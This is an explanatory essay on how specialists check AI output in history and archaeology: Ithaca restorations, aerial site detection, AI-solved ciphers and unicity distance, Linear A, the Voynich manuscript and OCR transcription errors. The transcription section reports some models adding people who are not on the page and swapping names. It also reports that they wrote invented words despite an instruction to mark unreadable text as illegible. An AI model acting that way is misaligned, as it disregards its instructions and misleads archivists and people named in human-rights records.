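# Checking AI Suggestions in History and Archaeology: When Specialists Can Verify Them and When They Cannot

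## What it means to check an AI suggestion about the past

Historians and archaeologists use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to propose missing words in damaged texts, date manuscripts and inscriptions, read scrolls too fragile to unroll, and pick out possible ancient sites in photographs taken from above. A specialist then decides whether to accept each proposal. How good that decision can be depends largely on what the specialist can compare the proposal with. In some cases a document or a patch of ground will settle the matter, but in others the specialist has little beyond a trained sense of what is likely.

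### A gap in a stone and a ring in a field

An Athenian decree, numbered *IG* II² 116 in the standard collection of Greek inscriptions, has a gap of six letters. Assael, Sommerschield and colleagues (2022), in *Restoring and attributing ancient texts using deep neural networks*, gave this gap to Ithaca, a neural network they had trained on tens of thousands of Greek inscriptions. Its top suggestion was *symmachia* ("alliance"), and the next few included *ekklesia* ("assembly") and *proxenia* (a formal tie between a state and a foreigner). All three words have eight letters in Greek and share the last two, so each fits the gap exactly, and each is the sort of word that appears in Athenian political decrees.

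To confirm "alliance", an epigrapher (a specialist in inscriptions) would ideally have the missing piece of stone or a second copy of the decree. Without either, the epigrapher can read the rest of the text to see what the Athenians were deciding, and look for other decrees with the same phrasing. Assael and colleagues mark "alliance" as correct, but when they ran Ithaca on the whole decree, which has lost 378 letters, they scored it against a modern scholarly edition. "Correct" in that exercise means that Ithaca's restoration matches the editors', which is encouraging but weaker evidence than the missing letters would be.

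A detection system might outline a faint ring in an aerial photograph of a cereal field as a probable prehistoric burial mound. The suggestion is reasonable, because buried ditches and walls affect how the crop above them grows, and the differences show from the air as cropmarks. But other things make marks too. Exmoor National Park's *Aerial Photographs in Archaeology* warns that fungus rings can look like the ditches around burial mounds, and that bands in the geology can resemble the ditches of hillforts. The Council for British Archaeology (2024) adds frost-cracks, pipelines and removed field boundaries.

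So, besides the photograph, the archaeologist needs pictures of the same field from other years, an old map that might show a vanished hedge, and in the end a trench across the ring. Walking the field may not help, since aerial photographs often reveal sites that are difficult or even impossible to see on the ground, according to Historic England's *Using Aerial Photographs*. But someone can dig to find out whether the ring is a ditch, while nobody can check a suggestion for six lost letters that directly unless the broken-off piece turns up.

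### Terms

A *lacuna* is a physical gap in a text. A *restoration* is proposed wording for lost or illegible text in a damaged inscription, papyrus or manuscript. *Attribution* means assigning a text or object to a place, date or author. For both restoration and attribution, scholars rely on *parallels*, which are other texts with similar wording, function or setting. For example, another treaty with the same formula around the word "alliance" would be a parallel for the restoration above. AI can also be used to find parallels. *Contextualizing ancient texts with generative neural networks* introduced Aeneas, a model that retrieves them for Latin inscriptions, on the ground that existing digital searches find only literal matches.

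A *known answer* is a correct answer established independently of the model, so that researchers can score the model's output against it. Lost text almost by definition has no known answer, so researchers use a *masked-text test*, in which they hide surviving letters and score the model on recovering them. Assael and colleagues hid one to ten letters at a time. *Top-1 accuracy* is how often the model's first choice is correct, and *top-20 accuracy* is how often the correct answer is among its first twenty. The *character error rate* is the number of letter edits needed to turn the proposal into the correct text, divided by the length of the correct text.

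### Four kinds of check

*Independent evidence* is evidence that the model did not use and that does not derive from its training data, such as an excavation or a radiocarbon date. In *AI-ming backwards* (2025), Pistola, Orrù and colleagues describe a good example from the Abu Ghraib district west of Baghdad. They used modern satellite images and American reconnaissance photographs from the 1960s and early 1970s to train a network to find tells, the mounds that form where people live and rebuild on one spot for centuries. The network gave very high probabilities to eight spots that the archaeologists had not picked out by their usual methods. The team visited all eight, looked for ancient pottery on the surface, and found it at four.

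The network used no pottery data, so the sherds could not repeat its mistakes, and they also dated the sites. Where sherds turn up, it is very hard to argue that a mark is only an effect of soil or light. Finding none is weaker evidence, because modern farming, canals and building had completely destroyed 31 of the 81 sites that the whole survey confirmed. An empty surface can mean that there was never a settlement or that very little of it is left. Pistola and colleagues count the empty spots as false positives, which seems the right default. Evidence of this kind is also slow to gather (their survey took two field campaigns, a year apart), and for some objects it barely exists, since radiocarbon dating, for instance, does not work on stone.

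A *consistency check* tests whether a proposed solution also explains material that was not used to find it. The longest-running example in Greek epigraphy predates AI. Many authoritative collections dated Athenian decrees by the shape of a single letter. Under the "three-bar sigma" rule, no public document with the older form of the letter *s* could be later than 446/5 BC. The rule gave early dates to a group of decrees central to the history of the Athenian empire. Assael and colleagues recount that those dates conflicted with contemporary literary accounts of Athenian policy.

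A clash like this shows that something is wrong, but not what. The rule might be false, or historians might be misreading the literary accounts. For a long time, few historians contested the rule. Agreement can also mislead, and it is weaker evidence the more easily a wrong solution could have passed. Turning ten further pages into sensible prose is a severe test of a cipher key, but matching the general politics of a decade is almost no test of a date.

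A *source check* compares the output with the document or image it is supposed to report. One such check did much to weaken the sigma rule. The Athenian decree about Egesta, a city in Sicily, has the three-bar sigma, and the letters naming that year's magistrate are badly worn. In 1990 researchers examined the stone with photo-enhancement and laser scanning and confirmed that the decree dates from 418 BC, not 458. Over the next decade historians assigned later dates to other decrees as well.

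Source checks are good at catching misreadings and inventions, but they can't settle what the source doesn't preserve. An epigrapher can measure the six-letter gap and examine any strokes along the broken edge. That would rule out a twelve-letter word, but not "alliance", "assembly" or *proxenia*.

The source a specialist checks against also matters. Ithaca was trained on published transcriptions, and Assael and colleagues deliberately kept earlier editors' restorations in them. If Ithaca's suggestion matches the printed edition, the model may therefore be repeating what an editor had already proposed. Assael and colleagues reply to the charge of circularity that Ithaca only offers possibilities for scholars to weigh, and that its reasoning is no more circular than any scholar's. I think that is a fair defence of using the model to generate ideas.

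 It gives no reason, though, to count agreement with the edition as confirmation.

Where none of these checks is available, experts can only make a *plausibility judgement*, which is an opinion that a proposal fits what is known, made without a known answer to compare it with. They can use it to rule out bad grammar, anachronisms and mounds in impossible places. It is much less useful for telling the right answer from a wrong but typical one, and a model that has learned the patterns of a large body of texts will tend to make typical errors. In the Abu Ghraib survey, all eight spots looked the right shape to the archaeologists, which was part of the reason they visited them, but only half produced pottery.

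In a trial of the AI model Aeneas, 23 historians found its contextual suggestions useful in 90% of cases and reported 44% more confidence in key tasks, according to Nature Asia. Both figures describe the historians' opinion of the help, so the accuracy of the suggestions has to be measured separately.

### Three errors, one of them invisible

A specialist who reviews AI suggestions can accept a wrong one, reject a right one, or miss something the system never suggested. People usually worry about the first error, which later work has some chance of exposing. Wrong rejections tend to go unnoticed, because nobody mounts an expedition to a spot that an archaeologist has already dismissed.

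Omissions are even harder to notice. Pistola and colleagues built a network designed to detect mounds. They explain that sites without mounds lack recurrent shapes and labelled examples, and would need a fundamentally different approach. An archaeologist who reviewed only the network's output, however carefully, would never come across a flat site.

Counting omissions requires searching the same ground by other means. *Unstructured satellite survey detects up to 20% of archaeological sites* tested satellite survey in three areas of coastal southern Peru that archaeologists had already surveyed on foot. In one area, they had walked lines eight metres apart. Even at its best, the satellite survey missed four sites in five.

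*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept automated advice without adequate checking, or to miss what it fails to flag. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) cite evidence of both forms from aviation and monitoring tasks. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that complacency, a closely related problem, occurs in experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it.

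### How many errors are left after review

Suppose that a share *p* of a system's suggestions are right. A checker corrects a share *d* of the wrong ones and replaces a share *f* of the right ones with something wrong. The share of errors left after review is:

(1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) + *p*·*f*

The first term is the wrong suggestions that the checker fails to correct, and the second is the right ones that the checker makes wrong. If *p* = 0.90, *d* = 0.50 and *f* = 0.02, then in 1,000 suggestions the checker corrects 50 of the 100 wrong ones and spoils 18 of the 900 right ones. That leaves 68 errors, so review cuts the error rate from 10% to 6.8%.

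If *d* falls to 0.10, as it might when the wrong suggestions look convincing and the checker is in a hurry, 90 wrong suggestions get through. The checker still spoils 18 right ones, so the error rate is 10.8%, slightly worse than the 10% from accepting everything unread.

Review reduces errors only if *d* is greater than *f*·*p*/(1 − *p*), which is 0.18 in this example. The threshold rises steeply as the system improves. With *f* held at 0.02:

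| Share of suggestions right (*p*) | Errors before review | Errors after, *d* = 0.50 | Errors after, *d* = 0.10 | *d* needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 40% | 21.2% | 37.2% | 0.03 |
| 0.90 | 10% | 6.8% | 10.8% | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 2.5% | 2.9% | impossible (above 1) |

In the last row, even a checker who caught every error would do net harm, because they would spoil about 2% of the output while correcting 1%. In practice, *f* would probably fall as people learned to leave a very good system's output alone, but *d* might well fall too.

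The formula simplifies in two ways that matter for scholarship. It has no term for omissions, and it assumes that the checker always reaches an answer. An editor who distrusts a restoration can instead print dots or hyphens for the missing letters, which avoids an error but gives up some information.

### Why *d* is usually unknown

A masked-text test is enough to estimate *p*. To estimate *d*, researchers also need a case-by-case record of what the system suggested and what the checker did with it. Most studies in scholarship do not report this. Assael and colleagues, for example, give the overall accuracy of historians working with Ithaca, which cannot be split into *d* and *f*. The 6.8% in the example above could come from a checker who corrects 32% of the wrong suggestions and never spoils a right one, or from one who corrects 95% of the wrong suggestions and spoils 7% of the right ones.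 The second checker would leave fewer errors than the first if the next batch of suggestions were worse.

Specialist time is another obstacle. The two graduate students who served as the unaided baseline for Ithaca averaged 50 restorations in two hours. If a system is right 90% of the time, 50 suggestions contain about five wrong ones, which are too few to estimate *d* precisely. Collecting 100 wrong suggestions at that pace would take one specialist about 40 hours. Even that would not help with real lacunae, because nobody knows which suggestions are wrong.

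Researchers can save time by planting errors. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues are developing a commercial test of how well people work with AI assistants, which they describe in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026). In one format, the candidate checks an AI draft into which a program has inserted mistakes. They use a program because the model refused when they told it to state a falsehood. They score both the errors that the candidate corrects and the true statements that the candidate changes, because scoring only the corrections would reward people for distrusting everything. These two measures correspond closely to *d* and *f*.

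A trial with many planted errors gives people good reason to be more suspicious than they would be in ordinary work, so it will probably overstate *d*. This follows from the signal detection theory that Peh and colleagues use. If all mistakes are equally bad, the evidence a checker should require before changing a statement rises with the odds that the statement is true. Those odds are nine to one when 90% of statements are right, but only one to one when half are. A trial with errors at their natural rate avoids this problem, but it would again take the specialist something like 40 hours.

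## Historical ciphers and undeciphered scripts

The original wording of an old cipher, like that of a gap in an inscription, is usually lost, so nobody can check a proposed solution against a known answer. Yet a codebreaker can be close to certain that a solution is right, and a sceptic can test it without trusting the person or model that found it. Such testing works less well for very short messages and mostly fails for scripts whose language is unknown.

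### The solutions of autumn 2026

In the autumn of 2026, people used general-purpose AI models to solve dozens of historical ciphers. Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October that people had used AI to solve most of them since mid-September, according to *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times. Tomokiyo expects some of the rest to remain unsolved for years because models have less relevant data to work with.

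One of the new solvers, Carter Church, an AI engineer at the security firm SentinelOne, worked on a coded letter from 1809. Napoleon's stepson Eugène, the viceroy of Italy, had sent it to General Auguste de Marmont, whose troops in Dalmatia were cut off from the rest of the French army. Church had only a blurry reproduction from a 1969 French army journal. He gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that image and one prompt, and had a reading six hours later, according to Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon*. The letter was a briefing on the position and size of French and allied forces just before Austria attacked.

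The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026) reports that the model first transcribed about 1,300 hand-drawn marks and sorted them into 155 signs. There are so many signs because the cipher is *homophonic*, meaning that several signs can stand for the same common letter. This hides the letter frequencies that codebreakers normally look for. The model then matched the message to a partial key that the historian Daniel Tant had catalogued but nobody had connected to it. The key supplied 33 letter values, and the model's own solving program filled in the rest, though five signs are still ambiguous because each appears only once.

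Church told AFP that he had needed to learn "very little" about codebreaking or the period. He asked Tomokiyo to verify the result, and Tomokiyo's list now marks the letter as solved.

### Why a stranger can check the answer

Church called the solution "mechanically testable". The solver publishes a transcription of the message and a key with one value for each sign, and the checker replaces every sign with its value. This is an unusually severe consistency check, because a sign that stands for *r* in line 2 must also stand for *r* in line 20, and nobody can adjust it where the text goes wrong. A key that fits one passage by luck will turn the other passages into gibberish, while the right key will turn them into continuous French. The checker can then compare the names, places and dates with other documents.

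*Breaking the Marmont Cipher, 1809* (Church, 2026) supplies a script that regenerates the reading, so anyone can repeat the substitution. The journal had printed the wrong date, and Church used the message's contents and nearby letters to redate it to March 1809.

The substitution part of the test is much stronger evidence than the historical part. GPT-6 Astra has presumably trained on many accounts of the 1809 war, so even an invented briefing might put the right generals in the right places. It would be very hard to invent one that also matched about 150 fixed values across 1,300 marks.

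But the model did the transcription too, and it could easily have read a blurred mark as whichever sign made the better word. To rule that out, someone would have to transcribe the plate again without seeing the solution. The risk is real, since existing transcription software often has trouble with invented signs, according to Hiru News. *Solving Historical Ciphers with AI*, a case study of GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o on encrypted postcards, treats transcription and decipherment as separate tasks, which makes errors easier to trace.

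The solver had even less freedom with a German radio message from 27 November 1918. *GPT-6 Astra Solves a WWI German Radio Cipher* (prinz, 2026) describes how the model applied a German key word already printed in a book on military ciphers. The 170 transmitted characters became 85 characters of telegraphic German, reporting that an English cruiser had reached Sevastopol and that an allied squadron would follow on the 26th. The log of HMS *Canterbury* records the ship's arrival on 24 November and a squadron's on the 26th. It also supplies a digit of the arrival date that is garbled in the decrypted text.

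This reading conflicts with the record, according to which the Germans adopted that key word only on 9 December. But 85 characters of nearly clean German are very unlikely to appear by chance, so the recorded date is more likely to be wrong than the reading.

### How much text is enough

In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, worked out how long a message must be before only one solution is likely to make sense. This length is the *unicity distance*:

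*U* = *H* / *D*

Here *H* is the key entropy. If all keys are equally likely, it is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible keys. *D* is the redundancy of the language per letter. A random letter from a 26-letter alphabet carries log₂ 26, or 4.7 bits, but a letter in English prose carries only about 1.5 bits because the neighbouring letters make it predictable. *D* for English is the difference, about 3.2 bits.

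To see where the ratio comes from, consider all possible strings of *N* letters. Only about one in 2^(3.2*N*) reads as English, and a wrong key has roughly that chance of producing something sensible. So the expected number of wrong keys that pass is:

2^(*H* − 3.2*N*)

The expected number of false solutions falls to one when *N*, the length of the message in letters, equals *H*/3.2, where *H* is the size of the key in bits. A simple substitution cipher, in which each letter always becomes the same other letter, has 26! keys, so *H* is about 88 bits and *N* is roughly 28 letters. At 40 letters, the expected number of false solutions is about one trillionth.

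A message much shorter than the unicity distance can have many solutions. Five signs of which only the third and fourth are the same could be HAPPY, FUNNY or SILLY, and even a skilled codebreaker cannot tell which from the signs alone. The Zodiac killer, who sent ciphers to California newspapers around 1970, included one of 13 signs that supposedly gave his name. Amateurs have fitted many names to it, but without further evidence nobody can show that any of them is right.

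The same calculation works for other systems, if French and German are about as redundant as English:

| System | Possible keys | Key entropy | Unicity distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift every letter by the same number of places | 26 | 4.7 bits | 2 letters |
| German army Enigma machine, usual count of settings | 1.6 × 10²⁰ | 67 bits | 21 letters |
| Simple substitution | 26! | 88 bits | 28 letters |
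| 155 signs, each standing for any letter | 26¹⁵⁵ | 729 bits | 228 letters |

The Marmont letter has more than five times the length it needs, even without Tant's partial key.

The Enigma row shows why a checker should ignore the solver's starting assumption. *GPT-6 Astra Breaks an Old Enigma Message* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account of how the model picked an unbroken message from a website and guessed that it contained the place name ROSENOW twice in a row. The model then wrote software to search for machine settings that would fit this guess. There are about 6 × 10¹⁹ strings of 14 letters, so two or three of the 1.6 × 10²⁰ settings would be expected to produce ROSENOWROSENOW at a given position by chance. Finding the name in the output is therefore almost no evidence that the key is correct. The German in the rest of the message confirms it.

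Diplomatic codes are harder, because they often had hundreds of signs for syllables, names and whole words. If a code has 500 signs, one for each item on a known list of 500, there are 500! possible keys, equivalent to about 3,770 bits. Each sign stands for more text than a letter does, so the redundancy per sign is also higher, perhaps 6 bits. That gives a unicity distance of around 630 signs, over twenty times the figure for simple substitution.

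Even this figure is optimistic, since codebreakers rarely know the list. It also applies to the key as a whole, and is little help in judging whether any one sign can be identified. If a sign for a town occurs once, in a sentence about troops leaving it, dozens of towns may fit. In a message of 630 signs, many of the key's 500 signs would occur once or not at all, so a codebreaker needs far more text to recover the whole key.

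Finding a second document sometimes makes a cipher solvable. A 1574 letter from Charles de Danzay, the French ambassador to Denmark, contains a coded paragraph that may have been too short to solve by analysis. *Reconstruction of a Cipher used by Charles de Danzay* (2026) describes how Sergey Ryabov reconstructed the cipher from a 1578 letter by the ambassador, on which someone had written the decipherment in the margin.

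### Free choices and loose ends

Shannon's calculation assumes that the solver knows the type of cipher and applies the key without exceptions. Every extra choice open to the solver enlarges the set of possible solutions, so a checker has to count it as part of the key.

Filler letters are a common example, because a solver has to decide which letters are meaningless and discard them. The National Archives' *Secret diplomatic message deciphered after 350 years* notes that without the original key nobody can be certain how many fillers the English agent William Perwich used. Other evidence helps in that case, because Matthew Brown, working alone, and a team of three both cracked the cipher, and the Venetian ambassador reported some of the same court news on the same day.

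A puzzle by the Scottish royalist Thomas Urquhart shows how to weigh such choices. It consists of two lines of 32 numbers, printed after a set of 32 petitions. Jaff (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich*, reports that Anthropic's model found a rule for it in 44 minutes. The first number in a line gives the position of a word in the first petition, the second number gives the position of a word in the second petition, and so on. The first letters of the 32 words found from each line of numbers spell one line of a rhyming prayer for Charles II.

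The rule leaves almost nothing to adjust, except that the Latin phrase *hinc inde* has to count as one word in one position. Even if the model had tried a million rules, that would add only 20 bits. About six letters of sensible English would outweigh that, and the prayer has 64 letters.

The model then applied the same idea to a 285-number cipher from another of Urquhart's books, using pages in place of petitions. It produced eight lines of royalist verse and an amen. Of the 275 numbers that give readable text, 231 point exactly to the first word on the page that begins with the required letter. Someone searching his own book for letters would choose words this way, and there is no reason to expect a false rule to produce the same pattern.

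The other 44 numbers are off by one to three words, which Jaff's post attributes to hyphenated words and similar problems in the digital text of the book. If a solver could shift all 275 numbers by up to three words either way, there would be about 770 bits of freedom against 880 bits of redundancy, and a false solution would become feasible. With only 44 shifts, each with a stated cause, the redundancy still far exceeds the freedom.

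Nine letters in the fifth line come out as CONERTHTO, and the model left them unread. This is mildly reassuring, because a solver who was adjusting the rule to produce readable text would probably have adjusted it there too. From the 159th number on, the rule works only with a shift of one page, which is a small flaw in the solution.

Whether Urquhart printed the shorter puzzle is a separate question that requires checking the sources. Soon after *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher* (Schneier, 2026) publicised the solution, readers' comments linked to a claimed refutation and to a report that the British Library's copy of the 1653 book lacks the puzzle. Another reader replied that a copy in the National Library of Scotland has it. If the puzzle were added later, the decipherment would still be correct but would no longer be evidence of what Urquhart wrote.

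Jaff had told the model to avoid ciphers that could support many plausible answers. That was sensible advice, but it means that this success provides little evidence about such ciphers.

### Linear A: an unknown language and no bilingual text

Linear A is a script of Bronze Age Crete. About 1,400 inscriptions survive, most of them very short, with some 7,400 signs in all. Many of the signs resemble those of Linear B, a later script that scholars can read. They can therefore pronounce much of Linear A, at least tentatively, but the resulting words do not match any language they know.

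If the texts were in Greek, a few hundred of the 7,400 signs would be enough to settle the key. A script with 90 syllable signs has 90! possible keys, or about 460 bits, and Shannon's formula gives the amount of text needed to choose among them. But the formula measures redundancy relative to a known language, and without one the checker cannot tell sense from nonsense. Not knowing which of 7,000 documented languages to try would add only about 13 bits, but Minoan, as scholars call the language, may not be close to any of them. A decipherer would have to recover its vocabulary and grammar from the same 7,400 signs, many of which are in lists of names, goods and quantities.

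Scholars can still use arithmetic to check the meanings of a few words, though not most. The word transcribed as *ku-ro* stands at the end of lists, next to a number that often equals the sum of the entries above it. It very probably means "total", and the arithmetic would convince even someone who knew nothing about the language.

The decipherment of Linear B is an example of a successful check. In 1952 Michael Ventris proposed sound values that made the tablets readable as an early form of Greek. The archaeologist Carl Blegen then tried those values on a newly excavated tablet from Pylos that Ventris had not used. The word beside a drawing of three-legged cauldrons read *ti-ri-po-de*, "tripods", and the descriptions of other vessels matched the number of handles in the drawings. The drawings partly served as a translation, and most scholars accepted the decipherment soon afterwards. Linear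 A has not been matched to a known language, and it has no bilingual inscription to supply translations.

### The Voynich manuscript

The Voynich manuscript, an illustrated codex now at Yale, is written on parchment from the early fifteenth century and contains more than 35,000 words in a script found nowhere else. If it were a simple substitution cipher in a known language, a single page would be enough to confirm the key. People have announced solutions for a century, but these usually fail because the method leaves the solver too many free choices.

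In the 1920s William Newbold claimed to have deciphered the Voynich manuscript. He read microscopic strokes in the letters as shorthand and rearranged the results into Latin. In 1931 John Manly argued that the strokes were cracks in the ink, and that Newbold's method of rearranging was loose enough to produce many different texts.

In January 2018 news outlets reported that AI had identified the language of the Voynich manuscript as Hebrew. The claim came from the computer scientists Bradley Hauer and Grzegorz Kondrak, who had tested three ways of identifying the language behind a substitution cipher in *Decoding Anagrammed Texts Written in an Unknown Language and Script* (2016). The best method was right 97% of the time on samples in 380 languages. Their results for the Voynich text pointed to Hebrew, assuming the scribe had left out the vowels and scrambled the letters within each word.

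Those assumptions use up much of the redundancy that a check depends on. A word of five different letters has 120 possible orders, which gives the solver nearly 7 bits of freedom per word, or 1.4 bits per letter. Leaving out vowels weakens the check further, because a short string of consonants is much more likely to match some Hebrew word. Kondrak said that over 80% of the decoded words were in a Hebrew dictionary, but interpreting that figure requires knowing how many dictionary words the same procedure finds in meaningless text.

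After some spelling corrections and a pass through Google Translate, the opening line began "She made recommendations to the priest". Even then it made little sense, and no one has since produced a key that turns page after page into readable Hebrew.

The 97% result is real, but every sample in the test was in one of the 380 languages, and the researchers knew how they had enciphered it. A program that ranks 380 languages will put one of them first even if the text is in another language or in no language at all.

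### Testing a method on scripts already read

Researchers who build programs to decipher lost languages face the same limitation. They cannot score a program on Linear A, so they test it on scripts that have already been deciphered and withhold the answer. *A Statistical Model for Lost Language Decipherment* (2010), by Benjamin Snyder, Regina Barzilay and Kevin Knight, tested a program on Ugaritic, which is related to Hebrew and was deciphered around 1930. The program matched 29 of the 30 Ugaritic letters to the right Hebrew ones. It also found the right Hebrew *cognate* (a word descended from the same ancestor) for 60% of the Ugaritic words that have one. *Neural Decipherment via Minimum-Cost Flow* (2019), by Jiaming Luo, Yuan Cao and Barzilay, correctly matched 67.3% of the Linear B words that have Greek cognates.

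These are good tests of whether a program can find the correspondences between two related languages. But the researchers told the program which related language to use. For Ugaritic and Linear B, identifying that language was a large part of the original decipherment, and for Linear A nobody knows whether a suitable relative survives. The tests also scored only words with cognates, so they don't measure how often the program finds a match for a word that has none. In an unread script, nobody knows in advance which words have cognates.

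A later program by Luo, Barzilay and others comes closer to the real problem, because it also estimates how closely an unread text is related to each candidate language. They checked it on known scripts and then applied it to Iberian, an ancient language of Spain that scholars can pronounce but not understand. It found no strong evidence for a link with Basque, which is in line with what most specialists now think. That agreement makes the result plausible but does not confirm it. Because the program can reject every candidate, its answer is more believable when it does name a language.

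Such tests are harder to run on general-purpose models. A model like GPT-6 Astra was almost certainly trained on published readings of Linear B and Ugaritic, so a correct answer might come from memory. A better test would use unpublished tablets, as Blegen did with the one from Pylos.

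## Machine transcriptions and citations checked against the archive

A letter in an archive still has its full wording, whereas a damaged inscription has lost some of it. If an AI model transcribes the letter, anyone who can read the handwriting can compare the transcription with the page. If a chatbot cites the letter by its catalogue number, an archivist can look the number up. Checking one line or one reference is usually quick and conclusive. Checking becomes much harder when a transcription runs to a million lines, or when nobody can find the record.

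### Garbled words and fluent ones

Historians use two kinds of software to transcribe handwriting. The older kind, the dedicated recogniser, converts the image of each line into a string of letters, sometimes with a small language model that favours common sequences. *Quid est VERITAS?* (2026) lists Transkribus, which came out of an EU-funded project, among the most widely adopted platforms in the humanities. Scholars can use it to train a recogniser on pages they have already transcribed.

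General multimodal models, such as Google's Gemini, accept images as well as text. They transcribe much as they write any other text, choosing each fragment to fit both the image and the words before it. Context helps them read smudged words that a recogniser couldn't, though it can also lead them to write a word that fits the sentence but isn't on the page.

If a recogniser reads an *e* as a *c*, the result is usually a non-word like "Gcneral", which a reader notices without looking at the image. A multimodal model's mistakes are more often real words. *Multimodal LLMs for Historical Dataset Construction from Archival Image Scans* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro, transcribing printed German patents, wrote *Verkoksung* ("coking") where the page has *Versteinung* ("turning to stone"). The two nouns begin and end alike, and either could plausibly appear in a patent, so a reader would have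 to look at the page to catch the error.

Recognisers make silent errors too, especially in numbers. If one misreads 1809 as 1800, the result is still a plausible date. Many surnames also differ from another surname by only one letter. So names and numbers need checking against the image, whichever software produced them.

The most detailed comparison of the two kinds of error, *When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026), uses typewriting rather than handwriting. It tests 17 systems on 175 pages from an archive of the Uruguayan dictatorship of 1973–1985, mostly typed reports scanned from microfilm in pure black and white with heavy noise. For privacy reasons, the team used only models that run on local computers, which excludes the large commercial ones. Some of the results are below. The word error rate is like the character error rate but counts whole words.

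| System | Type | Character error rate, median page | Character error rate, mean | Word error rate, median page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 (reasoning) | General multimodal | 1.72% | 11.17% | 5.01% |
| Surya-OCR | Multimodal, built for documents | 4.00% | 8.87% | 11.38% |
| Dots-OCR | Multimodal, built for documents | 5.54% | 19.82% | 14.21% |
| DocTR | Traditional | 5.74% | 10.23% | 25.15% |
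| Tesseract | Traditional | 11.86% | 20.92% | 29.63% |

On a typical page, Dots-OCR and DocTR get about the same share of characters wrong, but DocTR's errors affect a quarter of the words and Dots-OCR's only a seventh. If a word averages six characters including its space, DocTR makes roughly 1.4 character errors per wrong word and Dots-OCR roughly 2.3. One wrong letter usually leaves a visible misspelling, while several in the same word more often mean that the model has replaced the word with another or skipped it.

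Qwen's mean error rate is more than six times its median because it does very well on most pages and fails badly on a few. Gardella and colleagues found that models sometimes skipped large parts of a page or got stuck repeating themselves. Anyone who opens the page can easily see failures like these.

Other errors are much harder to see. In lists of names, some models added people who were not on the page, even where the text was clear. They also replaced the names of people and countries with others, mostly in legible passages. Although the prompt included an instruction to mark unreadable text as illegible, most models wrote plausible words where no text was recoverable. Different models wrote different words, which suggests that the words came from language patterns the models had learned and not from the image.

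Swapping one name for another barely changes the character error rate. On a page of 2,000 characters, writing "Gómez" for "Pérez" changes three letters and raises the rate by 0.15 percentage points. In an archive that people use to investigate human rights abuses, that error could put the wrong person in a police report. Gardella and colleagues describe such errors but don't count them, so their frequency is still unknown.

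Silent spelling correction is a milder problem, although it can destroy evidence about who wrote a text and how well they could spell. It is also inconsistent. Qwen corrected *avejas*, a misspelling of the Spanish for "bees", but not *permamentes*, a misspelling of *permanentes*. A historian who finds a correct spelling in the transcription therefore cannot tell whether it came from the typist or the model.

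### What the error rates depend on

In 2024 Mark Humphries and colleagues tested general models on English manuscripts from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries and got character error rates of 5–7%, according to *Quid est VERITAS?*. Later tests on other material show that error rates depend heavily on the script and language.

*Democratizing the medieval English legal tradition* (2026) covers handwritten records of the medieval English courts. A recogniser built for these records had a character error rate of 6.0%, which fell to 3.8% when the team added Gemini. Recognisers that other groups had trained on medieval handwriting had rates of 29–47% on the same material. Even the best combination got about one word in eight wrong. Comments from palaeographers (specialists in old handwriting) also revealed problems that the error rates did not reflect.

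Scores vary even more across languages. *CHURRO* (2025) scores transcriptions of handwritten pages in 21 groups of languages by their similarity to the correct text, with 100 for a perfect match. Even if the best available system's output were chosen every time, the score would be 93 for Italian, 76 for Latin and 33 for Khmer. Some errors are simple, such as writing *o* for *ø*, but others omit whole passages. One transcription began halfway down the left-hand column.

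Models sometimes make a text's spelling more archaic as well as modernise it. *Quid est VERITAS?* lists this "over-historicisation" among the pitfalls in its review of a test of 12 multimodal models on eighteenth-century Russian texts. *Evaluating LLMs for Historical Document OCR* (2025) describes the same tendency in Russian print of that century, where models often inserted obsolete letters that the printers had not used, mixing up the spelling of different periods. A checker who expects modernisation could easily miss these errors, because an archaic spelling looks like a sign of faithful copying.

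People make transcription errors too. The German patent study compared transcriptions by Gemini 2.5 Pro and by the project's research assistants with a corrected version. Gemini's was closer to the corrected version in 27 of 41 files. The study also discusses five notable hallucinations by Gemini, including *Verkoksung*. An archive could reasonably prefer the more accurate transcription, but its remaining errors may be harder to spot.

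Checking a transcription against an image of the page is less reliable when the image is poor. *Multimodal LLMs for OCR, OCR Post-Correction, and Named Entity Recognition* (2025) found that Gemini 2.0 Flash matched or beat Transkribus models on most of the historical directories it covered. All the systems did worst on a Frankfurt directory of 1778, possibly because earlier cleanup of the scans had removed useful detail. A person checking against those scans would have the same difficulty and might need to see the original book.

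The accuracy a transcription needs depends on its use. *Which papyrus HTR is good enough?* (2026) measured how well four tasks in the study of Greek papyri tolerate transcription errors. One task still works at a character error rate of 20%, while another needs 3%. *ICDAR 2026 HIPE-OCRepair Competition on LLM-Assisted OCR Post-Correction for Historical Documents* (2026) judged corrected text mainly by its value for search and favoured good language over an exact copy of the source. A model that tidies spelling can do well by that standard and still be a poor choice for preparing a scholarly edition.

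### From one line to a million

If comparing a transcribed line with its image takes half a minute, checking a million lines would take about 8,300 hours, or more than four years of full-time work. Most projects can't spare that much time, so they have to check a random sample.

If a share *e* of all lines contain an error, the chance that *n* randomly chosen lines are all correct is (1 − *e*)^*n*. To find the highest error rate that is still believable after a clean sample, at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

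(1 − *e*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *e*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *e*, ln(1 − *e*) is close to −*e*, so:

*e* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. If 300 checked lines contain no errors, the true error rate could still be about 1%. A transcription with errors in 1% of its lines would pass such a test about one time in twenty, since 0.99^300 is 0.049.

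| Random lines checked, no errors found | Highest error rate still believable | Bad lines possible in a million | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 2.5 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 25 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 250 |

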